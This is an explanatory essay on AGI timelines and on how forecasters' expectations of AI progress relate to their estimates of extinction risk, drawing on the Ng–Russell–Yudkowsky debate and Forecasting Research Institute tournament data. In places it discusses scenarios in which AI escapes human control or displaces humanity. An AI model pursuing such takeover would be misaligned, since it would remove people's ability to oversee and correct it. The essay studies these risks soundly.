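*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) distinguishes the public debate over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a threat or a blessing from the less visible, more basic question of whether AGI will transform the world at all. AGI here means AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. Disagreement about whether it will arrive can by itself lead people to different risk estimates.

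Anna and Ben both put the conditional risk at 10%. Both think that if catastrophe comes, it will follow the arrival of human-level AI at once, and both ignore the risk from weaker AI. Anna gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 95% chance by 2100. Ben gives it 10% and 55%. Both are sure that it will arrive eventually. Multiplying the chance of arrival by the conditional risk gives their risk estimates:

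| Illustration only | By 2050 | By 2100 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Ben | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| Ben, if longer preparation halves the conditional risk | 0.5% | 2.75% | 5% |

Anna's estimate is eight times Ben's for 2050, less than twice his for 2100, and the same as his in the long run. A pollster who asked them only about 2050 would think they disagreed deeply about whether AI is dangerous, even though they agree on that. Similarly, some real forecasters whose estimates for 2100 are far apart give much closer estimates for the next thousand years.

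The last row adds the belief that extra time reduces the risk. If Ben expects researchers to use the extra decades to learn how to control AI, and thinks this will halve the conditional risk, his estimates fall to 2.75% by 2100 and 5% ever. Those figures are slightly too low, because if human-level AI did arrive by 2050, people would have had no more time to prepare than Anna expects. The halving should apply only to later arrivals, which gives 1% by 2050, 3.25% by 2100 and 5.5% ever. Extra time could also raise the risk, because by the time AI arrives in Ben's slower world, armies and banks may depend so heavily on software that nobody can easily take control back from it.

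The estimates also depend on the assumption that catastrophe immediately follows human-level AI. If losing control took thirty years, a catastrophe by 2050 would require human-level AI to have arrived by 2020, so both estimates for 2050 would fall to zero. Anna could then expect human-level AI very soon and still see no chance of an existential catastrophe in the next two decades.

### Ng's comparison with Mars

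Ben's estimates are lower than Anna's, but 5.5% by 2100 is still high enough to worry about. Many people who think human-level AI is distant go further and conclude that nobody needs to worry about it. The best-known version of this argument comes from Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher. In February 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he said in an interview for Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

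Ng said that an AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away. He compared the problem to pollution on a crowded Mars. People might be dying of it in hundreds of years, and it would then be a pressing problem, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He also thought human-level AI would need new ideas, partly because translation programs had been trained on far more matching English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. He inferred that the programs must learn very differently from people.

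Ng's 2015 comparison was about how researchers should spend their working hours, but his later versions were about whether to worry at all. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." In a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" A commenter in the 2015 forum discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI) had already argued that since it would be absurd to work on overpopulation on Mars, Ng must be calling the worry about AI ridiculous, not merely premature.

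Ng now expects AGI much sooner than his 2015 phrase "hundreds of years" might suggest, although he wasn't describing quite the same thing then. In February 2026, he said that AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can was decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. In R&D World, also in 2026, he acknowledged that AI carries risks but objected to the story that it is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". He had made a similar objection in 2015, when he said he saw no realistic path from the software he worked on to software that turned evil. His objection to the takeover story doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so a shorter timeline alone may do little to change his mind.

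### Russell's asteroid

Russell replies to Ng that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. He thinks that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, we would begin an emergency project immediately rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

Russell also calls the Mars comparison false. It sounds convincing partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but governments and companies are already spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He instead compares AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

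The asteroid analogy is a good argument against doing nothing just because a danger is distant, but it fits AI less well. Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will be in fifty years, and engineers know roughly what they would have to do, which is to push it off course. In 2015 nobody knew what human-level AI would look like, when it would arrive or whether it would be hostile to human interests. Ng said the danger was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively, and a better estimate of the date wouldn't have shown him what work to do.

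In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, responds to this defence. He points to several lists of research problems that people could already work on. He says that even someone who found them all worthless should spend two hours by the clock trying to think of something better before announcing that nothing can be done. He also argues, with an example he credits to Russell, that if we knew aliens were going to land in thirty years, being unable to think of any way to prepare would make people more frightened.

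### Whether a clear warning will come first

Yudkowsky's essay argues that there won't be an unmistakable sign before AGI arrives, which would make waiting harder to defend. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. By his account, five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

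He thinks there will be many signs of progress in AI but no clear alarm. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Sceptics can respond to each new success by saying that the task was easier than it had seemed. Experts can't be relied on to raise the alarm either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the work had even less chance of predicting these breakthroughs, because a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows.

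Yudkowsky suspects that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. This will always mislead them, because experts are hired to work on problems that a student couldn't solve in a week. He once questioned a panel of famous researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples, one of which was a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

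The Wright and Fermi stories show less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky picked two predictions that failed. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it was. The stories show that an expert's "fifty years" is weak evidence of a long wait, but they don't show that the wait will be short. In the forum comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until you get a one. At every point before the one comes up, you should expect to need another twenty rolls on average. Just before it comes up, that estimate is wrong even though your reasoning is sound.

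The die also shows why "twenty years away" is a poor reason to do nothing for twenty years. If each roll stands for a year, the chance of rolling a one within the next five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. AI progress doesn't work like a die, and someone may have good reasons to rule out an early arrival, but a late best guess doesn't rule it out by itself.

Etzioni, by contrast, expects warnings in time to act. In a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with objections, he compares them to the canaries that miners took underground to detect gas. He proposes four: AI that frames its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors, and a voice assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. Once AI reaches one of these milestones, he says, we will have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. Until then,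 he thinks Ng is right.

The objector answers that some of these abilities are so general that human-level AI would probably follow soon after, leaving little time for a difficult job. He compares Etzioni's plan to refusing to fund public health agencies until an epidemic has started. Etzioni's canaries have also proved hard to interpret as warnings. He complained in the article that Amazon's Alexa couldn't work out what "it" meant in a question about a trophy that didn't fit in a bag. Chatbots now answer such questions easily and converse at length about almost anything, so at least one of the warnings seems to have arrived. Researchers still disagree about whether human-level AI is close, and in 2026 Ng estimated that it was decades away.

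This persistent disagreement is roughly what Yudkowsky predicted, but he was too pessimistic about who would speak up. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep mocking the worry almost until the end. In July 2026, senior figures from several leading companies, including the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, signed a statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter. It says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Yudkowsky could reply that the end may still be years away, or that one statement is still only an ambiguous sign of danger.

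A limited disaster or near miss, which writers on AI risk call a warning shot, might persuade people where a technical achievement doesn't. In the forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, the writer says they had found the arguments for danger intellectually convincing since 2022, but that the arguments felt real only after the attack on Hugging Face. One person's account can't show how common this is, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that people interpret the same evidence of AI risk differently. Even a warning that everyone believed might not slow anyone down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a limited disaster barely changes the pressure to deploy first unless it leads governments to change the incentives, for example by making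 developers liable for the harm they cause.

### When it is reasonable to wait

Waiting for a reliable sign that human-level AI is coming is safe only if the sign comes at least as far ahead as the time needed to prepare. Etzioni can wait because he thinks the main tasks are off-switches and a list of forbidden actions, which might take a few years. The two World Economic Forum writers expected human-level AI to arrive late, but they couldn't wait because they thought the safety work would take decades. People who seem to disagree about AI progress may actually disagree about how hard the safety work is.

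Someone who is certain that human-level AI is at least two centuries away doesn't need a warning sign yet, because few people think preparation will take that long. This is the strongest form of Ng's 2015 position, and it depends on that certainty. Someone whose best guess is forty years, but who admits a fair chance of ten, is relying on a warning sign appearing in time, whether or not they realise it.

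People could make warnings more reliable. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying early signs of transformative progress in AI, so that governments and the public can prepare. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and that researchers could likewise agree on an advance that would serve as a warning and practise changing course in response. That might make the advance harder to explain away, though the researchers could still change their minds about what it meant.

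It can also be reasonable to put other problems first. Ng thought the loss of jobs to machines was a bigger worry, and Etzioni wanted more attention for employment and for discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Ben could agree with them and spend his career on job losses, particularly if he thought he had nothing useful to add to safety research. He would be deciding where his effort does the most good, and his risk estimate would still be 5.5% by 2100. Similarly, a government can spend far more on hospitals than on looking for asteroids without claiming that no asteroid will ever hit us. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is not yet a serious threat may be ranking problems in the same way, and the pollster can't infer from a low ranking what probability they would give.

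## Forecasts of AI checked against results, and the risk estimates of those who made them

In the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, a group of forecasters estimated how good AI would be at mathematics within a few years and how likely it was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The mathematics questions now have answers, so we can check whether the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress also gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk.

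### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, studies how to make forecasts more accurate. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics. The experts typically worked at universities, research labs and think tanks, where they studied threats to humanity. Only about thirty specialised in AI.

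*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed these forecasts in online teams, at first with only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. At the end they read what other teams had written and could revise their forecasts once more. The organisers paid people for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

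Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the people who made them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore asked participants to predict the other participants' forecasts as well as give their own, and rewarded those who predicted the others' forecasts best. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think hard about such questions, but it rewards knowing what other people believe, and they may all be wrong.

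After four months of paid debate, the superforecasters and the experts still disagreed almost as much as they had at the start. Their largest disagreement was about AI.

### What they expected of AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

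| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

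Events given a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven, so one such surprise doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster made a mistake. Four surprises in the same direction are much harder to excuse. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. They weren't independent, because a good year for AI raises every score at once, so the real figures would be far less extreme. The experts gave the olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so that result alone favours the experts' forecast by nearly four to one. Survival to 2100, by contrast, would be only very weak evidence for a low forecast of extinction over a high one.

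Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation), the superforecasters expected developers to spend $35 million on the largest training run of 2024, while the experts expected $60 million. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts, the careers charity 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about growth in the computing power used for training have already proved wrong.

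### What they expected AI to do to us

In a post she wrote with the institute, Hadshar gives the median risk estimates. A catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' estimate divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
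| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The group that underestimated AI progress more also gave the lower risk estimates, as the statistical reading of the claim predicts. But a comparison of two groups is in effect a single observation, and these groups differed in many other ways. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, and taking part in it could raise both a person's expectations of AI and their estimate of the danger. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

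The gap between the groups narrows as the date gets later, from a factor of 200 to a factor of 8. Anna and Ben, who disagreed only about when human-level AI would arrive, showed the same pattern, so some of the disagreement in the tournament was probably about timing. Another question in the tournament makes it possible to estimate how much. It asked for the probability that Bostrom would affirm by a certain date that AGI existed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave about 21% for 2050 and the AI experts gave 46%. For 2100 they gave 75% and 87%, respectively.

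If the groups had disagreed only about timing, the experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 should have been about 1.2 times the superforecasters', since 87% is about 1.2 times 75%. If catastrophe came fifty years after AGI, AGI would have to arrive by 2050 to cause extinction by 2100, and the ratio should have been about 2.2. The actual ratio was 8. Only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom, so their figures are rough, but no plausible correction would raise 1.2 or 2.2 to 8. Most of the disagreement about extinction must therefore have come from something other than timing.

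After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world just as deeply. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. People who expected little of AI therefore raised their risk estimates a great deal when they imagined being wrong about it. That supports the corrective reading, although people may respond differently to a hypothetical than to actual news. But even with the assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was half what the experts had given without it. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' under the shared assumption, down from about nine times.

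Some of that remaining gap could come from beliefs about capability. Two people can both assume that AI will replace human workers, while only one expects it to become far more capable than any human. One argument teams recorded for a low estimate was that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, partly because millions of people live in very remote places. How reassuring that is depends on how capable you think AI could become. Other arguments were not about capability, such as the expectation that regulation would work or that people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems.

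When the organisers extended the period to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters estimated 3% and the experts 7%. The experts' estimate was now only a little over twice the superforecasters', perhaps because the superforecasters expected any disaster to take much longer. The superforecasters were also less dismissive of AI risk than their estimates might suggest. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

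The exact values of these estimates deserve little weight, because they can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, because experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on both groups could still be large.

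### Why accuracy did not go with risk estimates across individuals

The institute also gave each participant an accuracy score for the short-range questions and compared it with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. At first this seems to contradict the comparison between groups, in which the people who forecast AI less accurately also gave lower risk estimates.

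However, the accuracy score covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI, and the superforecasters did better than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Someone who generally expects new technology to disappoint would have done badly on AI and well on hydrogen, and these results would have partly cancelled out in the score.

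The overall score was a weak measure of foresight about AI. The institute tested a "no-change" forecast, which predicts that everything will stay as it is. This forecast would have missed the entire rise of AI since 2022, yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat it on average. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that barely moved, and a no-change forecast is hard to beat on those.

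Some arithmetic shows how small a correlation the difference between the groups could have produced. Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely individuals are spread). For two groups of equal size, the difference between them adds

d₁ × d₂ / 4

to the correlation across everyone, where d₁ is the gap between the groups in accuracy and d₂ the gap in risk estimates, both in standard deviations. Even if the risk estimates were a full standard deviation apart, this would add only 0.18 × 1 / 4, or about 0.05. A study of 169 people can't distinguish a correlation that small from zero.

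Estimates also varied enormously within the groups. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, compares the high and low estimates for several kinds of risk. Even without the zeros, the 95th percentile estimate for each risk was thousands of times the 5th percentile estimate. Many individual superforecasters can therefore be more worried than many individual experts, even when the two groups have quite different medians.

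A proper test of the statistical reading would compare each person's forecasts on the AI questions alone with their estimate of AI risk. The institute's summary of its accuracy report doesn't include this comparison. The near-zero correlations therefore show that general forecasting accuracy isn't associated with any particular view of the risk, but they provide very little evidence about underestimating AI.

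Other evidence from the tournament counts against the statistical reading. The organisers found that the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. So the most alarmed participants were not simply people who expected much faster progress in the next few years.

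Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when events can't soon prove them wrong. If so, the short-range forecasts are more disciplined than the long-range fears. But the same pattern would appear if two people agreed about the next three years and disagreed, for good reasons, about whether anyone could control superhuman AI, so the forecasts are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

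People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Doubts about AI can't easily explain a low estimate for nuclear war, so the differences between people may partly reflect general optimism or pessimism. That can't be the whole explanation, because the experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about nuclear war than about AI.

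Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, is another way to identify good forecasters, and the AI experts who did best on it were less worried. The top fifth gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. That top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters also outscored the experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar suggests this could be because they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts.

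Some forecasters with excellent records are more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster in the tournament. Samotsvety, a group of especially successful superforecasters who have studied AI more closely, gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030 in a 2023 forecast reported by 80,000 Hours. A commenter on the tournament announcement notes that Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd both did very well in a general forecasting contest and both give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but warns that this is a tiny sample from an overlapping community. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, so it is also unclear how much a good short-range record should count.

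### Earlier and later forecasts that were too low

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, set up a contest to predict AI scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on such benchmarks fell in "the far right tail" of predictions by both AI experts and superforecasters, who had considered scores that high very unlikely. Steinhardt repeated the exercise, and by the second year machine learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. His own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated.

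*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the professional forecasters did. The two accounts may differ because they cover different years, and the researchers' forecasts improved in between. Either way, AI experts have not reliably avoided underestimating AI progress.

Steinhardt's contests and the tournament shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. They used some of the same benchmarks during the same few years, when language models were improving very quickly. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have done poorly in all of them.

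Biology provides a more independent case. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results of a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts had expected AI to take until 2030 to reach one critical threshold, but it reached it in early 2025. The participants also judged that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

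This is some of the clearest evidence that underestimating AI can lead people to underestimate a risk from it. The experts thought certain capabilities would increase the danger, and they were wrong about when AI would have them. Anyone who had assumed those capabilities were five years away would have underestimated the current risk by their own standards. But this risk is of an epidemic rather than an existential catastrophe, and the link between capability and danger is much more direct than in arguments about losing control of superhuman AI.

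### Forecasts that were about right or too high

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, suggests that underestimation is not inevitable. It asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. These people already expected a lot of AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

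| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

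The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. The overestimate may be partly due to flaws in the test. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained it, but OpenAI later reported, in a February 2026 audit, that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only about 84%. Some models could have scored higher, though, because they had seen problems in training and could have learned which answers the tests accept.

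The survey respondents had an easier task than the calmer superforecasters of 2022, because they forecast one year ahead rather than about three, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that worried people see AI more clearly. OpenAI had also announced a model called o3 around the time of the survey, with much higher scores on some of these benchmarks, so later respondents knew that a jump had already happened. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, though the difference was not statistically significant. So expecting such machines soon didn't help people predict the next year's progress, even if it made them more optimistic about particular benchmarks.

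The same forecasters were less accurate on questions other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

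Epoch AI associates the survey with the outlook of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, has given a median date for AGI of around 2031, though readers often take the title as a forecast of when this will happen. Slower progress than the scenario describes would be evidence against its dates, but much weaker evidence against the idea that AI could automate its own development within a decade.

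In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave an even chance that a weak form of AGI would exist by 2028 and a stronger form by 2040. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 for the weaker form and October 2032 for the stronger. After nearly four years of surprising benchmark results, the forecast for the stronger form was about eight years earlier, and the forecast for the weaker form was roughly unchanged. Weak and inconclusive evidence from before 2022 suggested that Metaculus forecasters had expected slightly more progress in AI than occurred.

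The most famous early forecasts greatly overestimated the pace of AI progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Predictions like these give people who remember them a reason to distrust new ones. But these early predictions came from a few enthusiasts, and people repeat them because they failed, so they show how confident experts can be wrong more than they show what most experts believed at the time.

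These cases suggest that since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, especially more than a year ahead. They don't show that people have always underestimated AI or always will, or that benchmark scores are a good measure of how close we are to human-level AI. Someone may expect AI to do very well on every test and still think AGI is decades away, because the tests leave out most of what makes human work difficult.

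### Expectations in 2026

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, along with a group of superforecasters. It surveys the same people about once a month. Its report *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares their answers in the first and eighth rounds about how important AI will be. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. The most common answer among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

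The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defining AGI as AI that outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast, assuming AGI comes before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had expected AGI clearly later than the experts did. The panels include different people and the definitions differ, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. But if timelines were the main reason for the disagreement about extinction in 2022, superforecasters and experts who now expect AGI at about the same time should also give similar estimates of extinction risk. A later study brought together 22 sceptical and worried participants to find out what else divides them.

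More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. The institute plans to use the 2030 results to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk from those who don't.

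## Why sceptical and worried forecasters disagree

In April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to work out why they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity, and 11 thought it a serious possibility. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds. If the sceptics gave low estimates of the risk because they doubted that machines would ever match people, that doubt should have emerged in these discussions.

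All 11 sceptics had taken part in the 2022 tournament and put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had explained their forecasts well. To find the worried group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and looked for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists who were likely to put the risk above 10%.

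The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They argued on an online forum, and each had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. On each call, both had to summarise the other's view and then look for questions whose answers might change their minds. The sceptics also read about AI risk beforehand and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

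The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not have counted. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

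Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk since GPT-4 came out. One of them went from 60% to 30%. GPT-4 was a large advance in capability, but people's reaction to it made these three less worried.

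The two groups seem to have understood each other fairly well. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, the sceptics and the worried group gave similar lists for each side. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the worried group's first argument, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

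Another commenter thinks that if an argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. Their disagreement is some reason to doubt the argument, but their records mostly cover political events less than two years ahead, and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress.

### Both groups expected human-level AI

The organisers asked how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. This is close to the definition of human-level AI used here. The median sceptic said 90% and the median worried participant 88%.

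If we ignore the risk from weaker AI, dividing each group's final risk estimate by its chance of human-level AI gives its conditional risk:

- Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
- Worried group: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

If the groups swapped their beliefs about whether human-level AI will arrive but kept their estimates of the risk if it does, the sceptics' overall estimate would still round to 0.12%, and the worried group's would rise from 20% to about 20.5%. Doubt about human-level AI could explain the whole gap only if the sceptics had given its arrival a chance of about 0.5%.

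These conditional risks are rough, because the participant with the median risk estimate may not be the one with the median AI forecast. Dividing each person's risk estimate by their AI forecast and then taking the median could give a different result. But only a very strange set of answers would turn 90% into anything like 0.5%. At least in this group, people who gave very low risk estimates mostly expected AI to become better than humans at almost all paid intellectual work.

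### How far AI goes after that

The groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three of them answering "never".

The sceptics had several reasons for expecting AI to beat humans in 95% of domains by 2100 but not to take charge for another 350 years. The remaining 5% might include very important tasks, much as the last few difficult situations have held up self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and an AI system would need them to control anything physical. Developers might run out of useful training data. People might also choose not to use the technology, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance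 that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the worried group.

Most of these are doubts about capability, though they concern superhuman AI rather than human-level AI. To illustrate how much of the gap they could explain, suppose that AI could cause an existential catastrophe only after displacing us, and that the median sceptic's 50% chance of displacement by 2450 is spread evenly over the years. The chance of displacement before 2100 is then about 9%, so the sceptics' overall risk of 0.12% implies a risk of about 1.3% once displacement has happened. The worried group gave displacement at least a 50% chance by 2100, which implies a risk after displacement of between 20% and 40%. The worried group's overall estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', but on these assumptions its estimate of the risk after displacement would be only 15 to 30 times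 theirs.

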